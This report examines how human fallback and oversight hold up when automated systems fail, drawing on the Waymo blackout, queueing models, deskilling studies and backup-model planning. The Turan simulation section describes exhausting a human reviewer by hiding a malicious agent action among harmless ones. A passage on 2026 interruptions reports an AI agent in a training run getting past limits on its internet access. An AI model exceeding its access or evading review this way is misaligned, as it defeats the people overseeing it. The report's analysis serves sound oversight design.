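3. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited.
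4. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking its cars or sending them back to depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

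Many of the questions arrived together, and a car that waits at a junction also holds up the traffic behind it. This may have been the problem, rather than the total number of questions. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer, 70 people could have dealt with them in 100 minutes. (Waymo hasn't published how many assistants were on duty that day.)

Officials described the effects on emergency services at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

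*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would arrive. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A city bus or tram was also delayed 41 minutes behind a stationary Waymo car. The city cautions that its records are incomplete and can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

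The hotline was the backup for cars that the assistants hadn't freed, but Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed the hotline too. The company apologised, but would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. According to Waymo, the trouble began at about 5 pm, nearly an hour before it suspended service.

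In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suspects that poor handling of requests also contributed. He writes that robotaxi companies often have poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many to answer, which can cause longer delays than the shortage of people alone would. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. Assistants may have to free these cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. Smith says he is speculating about Waymo.

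The blackout also showed a dependence on people that the companies' assurances leave out. Waymo is right that its software always stays in control, but if the software decides to wait for a person, the car depends on that person to get moving again.

### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo says it has since added an alert that goes off when questions about dark signals spike. Its staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars the reason the lights are off and reduces the number of questions. At the hearing, the company said it had trained its hotline staff further and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

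The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules four months after the blackout. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, companies must direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes. Remote assistants must meet licensing and training standards, and the DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet if public safety requires it. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

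The DMV's announcement mentions no minimum number of assistants. That may be sensible, because a fixed number would quickly become outdated as the software improved. Regulating response time is better, provided that companies also have to meet the limit in an emergency. San Francisco has also asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises to test them, and data on where cars stop and for how long.

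Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who studies automated vehicles at George Mason University, also sees the blackout as a reason to regulate remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the practice. His office has promised a bill covering latency, qualifications and reporting.

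### A queue with 70 people

Queueing arithmetic explains how a service can run smoothly for months and then fail within an hour. The request rates here are invented because Waymo keeps its own secret.

Suppose 3,000 cars each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes a person one minute. That makes 50 questions a minute. The 70 people on duty can answer 70 a minute, so they are busy 71% of the time. If the questions arrive at random, then by Erlang C, the formula call centres use to plan staffing, only about 0.5% of them have to wait, and those wait about three seconds on average.

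If the number of questions doubles to 6,000 an hour, the staff can still answer only 4,200, so the queue grows by 1,800 an hour. After an hour, a new question has 1,800 others ahead of it and waits about 26 minutes. If demand then returns to 3,000 an hour, the staff can reduce the queue by only 1,200 questions an hour, so it takes another hour and a half to clear.

The queue grows for as long as demand stays above 4,200 questions an hour, and a manager would get little warning before that happens. Demand could rise by a third, to 3,990 an hour, and the average wait would still be only about ten seconds.

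The 26-minute wait applies only if questions keep arriving at the same rate, but a car that is waiting for one answer probably won't ask something else. If each car asks again only after another half-hour of driving, the wait is about 10 minutes after an hour and levels off near 12. By then about 900 cars are stopped, with 830 in the queue and 70 being helped by an assistant. The shortage of assistants limits the number of cars on the move by leaving the others wherever they happened to stop.

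### Why an average ratio says so little

Whether one assistant for every 43 cars is enough depends on the size of the fleet. At the same invented rates, about 32% of questions would have to wait at a small company with seven people for 300 cars, compared with 0.5% at the large company. In a large fleet, a burst of questions from some cars usually coincides with a lull from others.

This advantage disappears when the questions have a common cause. Suppose a blackout makes each of 829 cars ask one extra question within ten minutes. The staff then receive about 133 questions a minute and can answer 70, so after ten minutes a new question waits nine minutes. The extra 829 questions add only 0.04% to the 2.16 million the fleet asks in a 30-day month, so a company that set its staffing by the monthly average wouldn't notice the surge.

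In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. It is based on the neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to deal with it.

*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise. It equals the time a robot runs between questions divided by the time each answer takes, plus one for the robot the person is currently helping. If a car drives for 60 minutes between questions and each answer takes one minute, the fan-out is 61. On that basis, 50 people could supervise 3,000 cars, so Waymo's 70 people seem to be more than enough.

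The formula assumes that each robot needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. If 61 cars share a single assistant and ask for help at random, independent times, they wait about six minutes on average, but if all 61 ask at once, the last one waits an hour. Later versions of the formula include the time robots spend waiting, but an estimate of that time from ordinary days would not account for the waits during the blackout.

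A single failure can make many software agents need a person at once. If a courier's tracking system goes down, every agent handling a delivery complaint may need a person within the same few minutes. A faulty update or an outage at the company that hosts the model can have the same effect. The shop should therefore work out which single event could stop most of its agents at once, and how many questions its staff would then receive.

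### Whether asking more can make a system less safe

When too many cases arrive, people can let them wait or spend less time on each. The 70 assistants could keep up with 6,000 questions an hour if they spent 42 seconds on each instead of 60, but their answers might get worse.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simulation to argue that sending a reviewer more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan wrote and labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting a folder or releasing software. A language model scored each action for risk. Those above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

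The reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity. After that, each further review lowers her chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% and stays there. With a capacity of 25, she reaches that level at the 65th review. Turan varied the share of actions sent to her and counted how many dangerous ones got through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send her | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if she reviewed everything |
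|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Each review uses up attention that later reviews need. Suppose a reviewer is already past her capacity and 20 dangerous actions are still to come. If one more review lowers her chance of catching each of them by two percentage points, she will miss 0.4 more of them on average. The extra review therefore makes the system safer only if it has more than a 40% chance of stopping a dangerous action itself.

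An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious policy that sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that sent her 26% resisted the attack until about 100 harmless actions, but it also failed when there were enough of them.

Turan assumed the decline of two points per review and the three capacities, without measuring anyone's fatigue, and says that the result follows from these assumptions. The simulated reviewer never recovers, whereas a real one could take a break or hand over to a colleague. Turan also thought that about two-thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking, far more than in ordinary work. A company therefore can't base its settings on the percentages in the table.

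Asking people too often plausibly makes them less careful, though the experiments on real people only partly support this. Anthropic's comparison of early and late prompts points that way, but Yan found no benefit from showing people fewer prompts. It is still unknown how many questions a day are too many.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the wider problem oversight saturation. Agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can follow, and each additional agent adds to the load. Reviewers begin to trust the output, approve by reflex and eventually disengage. Reid and colleagues warn that this can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

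A short queue can be a sign of rushed review, since a supervisor who approves every refund in four seconds never has a backlog. Reid and colleagues therefore want companies to track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each decision, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. They also recommend a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. When the load exceeds it, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They don't test these recommendations.

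### Ways to handle a surge

Extra staff are the most obvious remedy and usually the most expensive. Waymo would need 140 people for its staff to be only 71% busy at 6,000 questions an hour, and they would be idle 64% of the time on an ordinary day. Staff on call cost less but arrive late. If 50 extra people started half an hour into the surge, 900 questions would already be waiting, and the larger team would need another 45 minutes to clear them.

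Having several centres doesn't by itself provide a reserve either. Waymo says that if one of its four sites fails, the others take over its work and the company can bring in more assistants. But at the invented rates, losing both Philippine sites would leave about 35 people, who could answer only 2,100 of the 3,000 questions arriving each hour, so the queue would grow even on a normal day.

A small reserve for one critical job, such as keeping an ambulance moving, is much better value. San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times in about five hours, or about once every ten minutes. If each call took three minutes and the calls came at random, two people who did nothing else could have answered about 96% of them immediately. But calls would bunch together and other callers would need help too, so a company might want four or five people, which is still a modest cost.

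Priorities are also easy to add, since they change only the order of the queue. Suppose that 600 of the 6,000 hourly questions are urgent and go first. People finish about one question a second, so an urgent one hardly waits. After an hour, the wait for the others is 30 minutes instead of 26. The hard part is recognising an urgent case. A car's software may not detect that the car is blocking an ambulance two streets away, so a dispatcher must be able to call and have that car moved to the front of the queue.

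When many questions have the same cause, one answer can settle them all. Waymo's new way of marking a blackout region does roughly this. But a mistake would then affect every car in the region, whereas the wrong answer in Austin affected only one. A company has time to check such an answer carefully. Two people checking it for ten minutes each would use 20 minutes of staff time, compared with 829 minutes to answer 829 cars separately.

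Cars can also send fewer requests. If Waymo's software resolves most requests before anyone answers, some of them may not be necessary, and the software should at least withdraw a request from the queue once it no longer needs an answer. Other requests do prevent mistakes. Markey asked the companies how often an assistant's input changes what the vehicle does, but Waymo also declined to disclose that, so outsiders can't judge how much the confirmations improved safety.

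How often an agent should ask also depends on how busy people are. For the shop's $500 cases, the agent should normally ask when its chance of error exceeds 2.2%. If a long queue adds $10 to the cost of each review by delaying other customers, the threshold rises to 4.2%. An agent with a fixed threshold asks too often during a surge, when people have the least time to answer.

The last remedy is to limit how many agents run at once. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, adds staff or moves work to another centre. If each car asked two questions an hour, 70 people could support 1,500 cars and be busy only 71% of the time. A company would lose half its service in such an emergency, but it would choose where to park the cars.

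Such a limit has to take effect early. In San Francisco, most reports of stationary robotaxis came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A car returning to the depot still has to get through junctions where the traffic lights are out, and may send more questions on the way. An alert triggered by a rise in questions, like the one Waymo has now added, could start the limit before a queue forms.

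A limit is easier to apply to software agents, because the shop can stop opening new conversations while its staff finish the old ones. But the limit doesn't help if the agent itself goes offline in the middle of a thousand conversations. At five minutes each, six employees would need almost 14 hours to handle them all. To reach everyone within an hour, the shop could never let the agent have more than 72 conversations open, and it would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. The shop would do better to prepare an automatic message that tells customers about the delay and asks whether their case is urgent, so that the employees can start with the urgent cases.

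## Whether people can still do the work when the agent stops

If the shop's agent has worked well all year, the six employees who take over its conversations may not have decided an ordinary refund request for months. They may be slow or make mistakes, and the people who knew the job best may have left.

### Why good automation makes takeover harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to an operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so a former expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. The machine also tends to fail in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than on a normal day.

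Operators can lose manual skill, especially timing. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They may also not know what the plant is doing when they have to take over. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to learn this.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. If the shop gets 100 claims a day and its agent escalates 20, each of the six employees decides three or four a day. If a better agent escalates only one claim in 1,000, each employee decides about one every 60 working days.

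Some of this doesn't apply to AI agents. Deciding a refund doesn't require precise timing, and most customers can wait an hour, while an aircraft crew may have only seconds. An agent that drafts emails can just stop, and Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. She also notes that operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of practice, so an agent that escalates a fifth of its cases may keep its reviewers in practice, at least on the hard ones.

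The concerns about losing knowledge and losing track of the current situation apply much better to office work. An employee who last decided a refund in March may not know that the policy changed in June, and a programmer who takes over an agent's half-finished code may never have read it. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software practitioner's essay, applies Bainbridge's argument to agents that do office work under a human monitor. The best measurements of what happens to experts come from medicine.

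### Colonoscopy without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the software turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

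The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

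AI may not have caused the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The doctors may have been busier or seen different kinds of patients, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, when it should have been higher if the software helped and nothing else had changed. Something that affected every examination, such as workload, could explain both declines. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

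Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, advised caution about blaming AI alone, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The review found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study.

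Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors probably did not forget how to find adenomas. They still did 47% of their examinations without it, which is far more practice than most companies would give their fallback staff. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when it is off. If so, more practice alone might not help.

In a newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations with at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

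| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days without AI in the same months |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill after the software was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. That is plausible, but the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. Given the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' final detection rate could be between roughly 23% and 31%, and the low end would be a fall almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations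 in the last phase. The trial also left out the smallest polyps, which may be the easiest to miss when attention slips.

Training with AI might even help people work without it later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection later performed better on their own than those who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

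### People who never learned the job alone

The experienced doctors in both studies had learned colonoscopy before the software arrived, but an employee who joins the shop next year will learn to handle refunds beside an agent. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested whether nearly 1,000 high-school students could still do maths without AI after practising with it. One group practised with a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another with a tutor instructed to protect learning, and a third without AI. The ordinary tutor raised practice scores by 48% and the protective one by 127%. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary tutor scored 17% lower than the group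 that had practised without AI. The protective tutor largely prevented this loss.

The students failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had, probably because many used the tutor to get answers. This suggests that a company's trainees should work out their own decision before they see the agent's. The students who did 48% better in practice did worse in the exam, so good results with an AI are a poor guide to how someone will cope without it.

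*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from observational data. It uses millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and links generative AI to less study time and less lasting knowledge. The study did not randomly assign students, so other changes in how they worked may explain part of this link.

People can also do worse within minutes of losing an AI's help, too soon to have forgotten how to do the work. In the reading experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026), some participants had AI help for part of a series of problems and then lost it. They solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% in a group that never had help. They skipped about 8%, more than the other group did, but skipping doesn't explain the whole gap. They also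 tried and failed to solve about 16%, more than the 11% that the other group either skipped or got wrong. They may have been paying less attention, or may have needed time to get back into doing the work themselves.

An employee who takes over from an agent might have the same trouble on her first few cases. The shop could give her two or three simple claims before the difficult ones, though nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

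### Bans, outages and four days without a chatbot

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late April. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the ban to study what happens when programmers suddenly lose a tool. They compared public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy with that in Austria, France and Spain. Their data cover more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the ban and the four after it began.

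Experienced programmers' overall output didn't change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day during the first two business days, and the effect then shrank. The ChatGPT of early 2023 often gave wrong answers to programming questions, so beginners may have lost more time to its mistakes than it saved them.

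An earlier version of the same study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian users' output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. The revised version replaced that finding, which is a good reason to distrust first estimates of how much an outage reduces output.

The ban is also weak evidence about deskilling. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so few people could have lost skills by relying on it. GitHub Copilot, another AI coding tool, remained available, and guides to getting round the ban soon appeared online. A company today would find it much harder to do without an agent that writes most of its code.

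*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied people who depended more heavily on chatbots. Ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, gave up chatbots for four working days and kept a diary. Many put tasks off, abandoned them or accepted lower standards. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, and a junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Participants felt they were burdening colleagues by asking for help, though some who did ask got better help than from the chatbot.

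Oh and colleagues interpret most of these problems as signs that people had reorganised their work around the tool rather than lost skill. That fits the frustration with search engines, which people can relearn quickly, but it fits less well with the finding that all ten participants thought chatbots had held back their skills. One said she would have refused to take part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The participants also knew when the four days would end, so postponing work was often sensible, whereas in a real outage they couldn't have known whether to wait.

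These studies describe different problems, which a manager could easily mistake for one another because the work is slow in every case.

| Why the work is slow | How a manager could tell | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The employee has forgotten how to do it | She did it well before the agent arrived, and is still slow after several days back | Regular practice |
| She never learned it | She has no record of doing it without an agent | Training before she joins the fallback team |
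| She can do it but isn't trying hard | She skips or postpones cases she later decides easily | A limited workload, and someone who checks what is left |
| The tool was part of the process | Everyone is slow at first and normal within days | Working logins, templates and written instructions |

Two interruptions in 2026 might have provided better evidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was out of service for roughly 18 days after its launch. In September, OpenAI said it would pause most training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access. There seems to be no public record of what users or staff did in either case, so we don't know how much work waited, moved to another model or went to people.

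Even good data on Fable 5 would probably show little about lost skill, because people had hardly had time to build their work around the new model and many could go back to the one they had used before. The OpenAI pause is closer to the situation this report is about, because a model without tools can still advise people but can't act for them. But the press mostly treated it as a pause in training, and it isn't clear how many customers noticed. A company that had such an interruption could learn a lot by checking its own records for which tasks waited, who or what finished the others, and how many had to be corrected.

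### When the staff have gone

A company can lose its human fallback through staff turnover, even if nobody's skills fade. Suppose ten employees decided refunds by hand before a shop installed its agent, and a quarter of those remaining leave each year. After three years, about four are left. If the shop trained the replacements only to supervise the agent, it now has fewer than half as many people with experience deciding refunds by hand.

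An organisation loses the ability to do the work faster when it dismisses the people who know how. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The finance workers' union objected that call volumes were rising. In August the bank apologised and offered the employees their jobs back. Because it reversed the decision within weeks, it could still keep people who knew the work.

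Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took longer. It had promoted its chatbot as able to do the work of hundreds of human agents, but started hiring people for customer service again in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs. The chatbot still answers routine questions, and people handle complicated ones.

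IBTimes UK also reports that Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years, after AI tools for quality control fell short. Ford hasn't said that it had dismissed those engineers because of AI. Some were former employees and others came from suppliers. Ford could hire experienced engineers because enough people elsewhere had kept their skills. That may not be possible in twenty years if every carmaker uses the same tools.

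Robert Half, a staffing firm, surveyed 2,000 US hiring managers. Of these, 32% said their organisation had cut a role or let someone go mainly because of AI or automation and later hired for the same role. Among that 32%, 40% said the company needed knowledge or context that the AI lacked, 38% said it had underestimated the need for human checking, and 35% said it had gained less productivity than expected.

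A staffing firm earns money when companies hire, so it has an interest in this result. The 32% is a share of managers, so it doesn't measure what share of the jobs cut because of AI came back. A manager at a company with 50,000 employees would answer yes even if the company had refilled only one role. The reasons are more useful for planning, because the most common one is knowledge that companies don't write down. For example, a new employee can learn the returns policy in a day, but not which courier has been breaking coffee machines since spring.

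Companies also switch customer-service agents off deliberately. In a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, 74% said they had rolled back or shut down such an agent, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*. Sinch, which sells customer-communications technology, commissioned the survey. The most common reasons were concerns about exposing customers' data (31%), false or embarrassing answers (22%) and poor records of what the agent had done (16%).

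Sinch argues that communications suppliers should provide more of the safety systems that companies now build themselves, so the finding helps its sales. The numbers are also a little odd, because only about two-thirds of respondents had agents running. Some may have shut theirs down completely or counted pilots. The share was even higher, at 81%, among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature. Sinch says this is because they notice failures sooner.

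Even if the true figure is half the reported 74%, a company should expect to switch its agent off at some point. The reported survey results don't show who answered customers afterwards. If a manager hesitates to stop a faulty agent because nobody else can do the work, she has lost some control over it, regardless of how the off switch is designed.

### What a tested fallback needs

Hospitals have dealt with computer failures for much longer than companies have used agents, and most have written procedures for working on paper. In *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, Larsen and colleagues (2018) searched about 80,000 reports of safety incidents in US hospitals and found 76 that happened while the records system was down. In 35 of them, staff hadn't followed the downtime procedure or there wasn't one. Staff had carried out the procedure successfully in only 21. Laboratory orders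 and results caused the most trouble, and staff often had difficulty identifying patients and passing information on.

These incident reports show that people may not use a procedure even when one exists, though incident reports can't show how often paper procedures fail. The shop's plan might also call for staff to process refunds manually when nobody has checked that they can log in.

A usable plan names the people who take over in each shift and someone to replace them if they are ill. Each of them needs a working account in the order and payment systems, with a high enough refund limit. They also need instructions that they can open when the agent's software is down. These instructions should cover claims the agent has half finished, since it is easy to pay one twice.

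But instructions can't cover everything. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then expect those operators to think for themselves. No trainer can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies and letting people practise solving problems with the information they have. In the shop, the employee might practise by working out why the order system shows an impossible delivery date.

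Bainbridge suggests giving operators regular practice by letting them run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or using a simulator if that is impossible. The shop could do this by sending a random 5% of ordinary claims to staff instead of the agent. At 100 claims a day and an average of 3.6 minutes per claim, that is about 18 minutes of work a day for the whole team. Each of six employees would decide about four claims a week without help.

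The shop should check whether this works, because the Polish doctors had far more practice and may still have got worse. Suppose employees used to be wrong on 5% of claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, the shop would need to check about 435 claims from before the agent arrived and 435 from now. At 25 practice claims a week, collecting the second set takes about four months. The shop has to save the first set as a baseline before it installs the agent.

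Practice on single claims doesn't show whether the whole team can take over, so the shop also needs a timed drill.

1. One morning, a manager switches the agent off for two hours. The employees know that drills happen but not when.
2. She records how long it takes before somebody notices, before the first employee is working, and before the team is deciding claims as fast as they arrive.
3. Employees decide real claims with their own logins and written instructions, and note anything that is missing or out of date.
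4. Another employee later checks a sample of the decisions for errors.
5. The agent comes back, but for the first half-hour it only suggests decisions, and the employees compare these with their own.

The last step also tests whether the agent is ready to return after a real fault. If the first drill would hurt customers, the shop could start with a copy of last month's claims, but it eventually has to test the real logins and phone lines.

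A two-hour drill every month for all six employees would take 144 staff hours a year, or about $5,200 at $36 an hour. Most of that time goes into deciding claims that a person or the agent would have had to decide anyway, so the real cost is lower. The drills would still be expensive for a company that has cut its staff to the minimum, because it would have to pay people to be available. A company that finds the cost unacceptable should instead plan for the work to stop when the agent does, and tell its customers how long they may have to wait.

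### Whether another model is a better backup

Many engineers would say the backup should be a second model rather than people, and for an ordinary outage they have a very good argument. A second model can start within seconds, take all thousand conversations at once and work at night, and it doesn't lose accuracy on the returns policy through lack of practice.

Suppose the agent's model and a backup model from another developer are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are unrelated, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year. Few companies could get less downtime by keeping a human team ready as the backup instead.

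But the two models' outages may share a cause. If a tenth of each model's downtime comes from something both depend on, both will be down at once for about four and a half hours a year, some 20 times as long as if their outages were independent. Oh and colleagues mention a November 2025 failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, that disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. A business that buys models from two developers but runs both through one cloud account can still lose both if that account fails.

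Whether a second model helps depends on why the first one stopped.

| What stopped the agent | Another model from the same developer | A model from another developer | A trained employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in one model | Probably works | Works | Works |
| An outage at the developer | Fails | Works | Works |
| A network or cloud failure that affects both developers | Fails | Fails | Works if her own systems are still running |
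| The developer pauses tool use by its strongest models | Works only if it is outside the pause | Works | Works |
| The refund tool is broken | Fails | Fails | Can take details, and pay if she has another approved way |
| The shop or a regulator stops automated refunds | Not allowed | Not allowed | Works |

A safety order can stop both models even when both are running normally. When a manager pauses the agent because it issued double refunds, she usually doesn't know whether the model, the instructions or the refund tool caused them. Switching automatically to a second model would undo her decision, so the software has to treat a deliberate pause differently from an outage.

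The same applies to a lender that suspends its model because it seems to reject some applicants unfairly. A replacement trained on the same past decisions may have the same flaw, and the lender shouldn't use it until somebody has checked. Until then, underwriters have to decide the applications or the applicants have to wait. If a government ordered all companies to stop a certain use of AI, buying from more developers would not help.

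A backup model also needs drills. The shop has probably adjusted its instructions to suit the first model, and the backup may interpret them differently, call the tools in another format or refuse requests that the first would accept. The shop could send it a small share of ordinary claims every day, as with the employees, to find such problems before an outage.

For most companies, it would make sense to use the second model in ordinary outages and keep a trained team for deliberate pauses, failures that affect both models, and cases beyond any agent's authority. That team could be much smaller than one that had to cover every outage. But this makes Bainbridge's problem worse. If the agent and its backup are down together for only four and a half hours a year, the team will get almost no practice unless the company schedules it.
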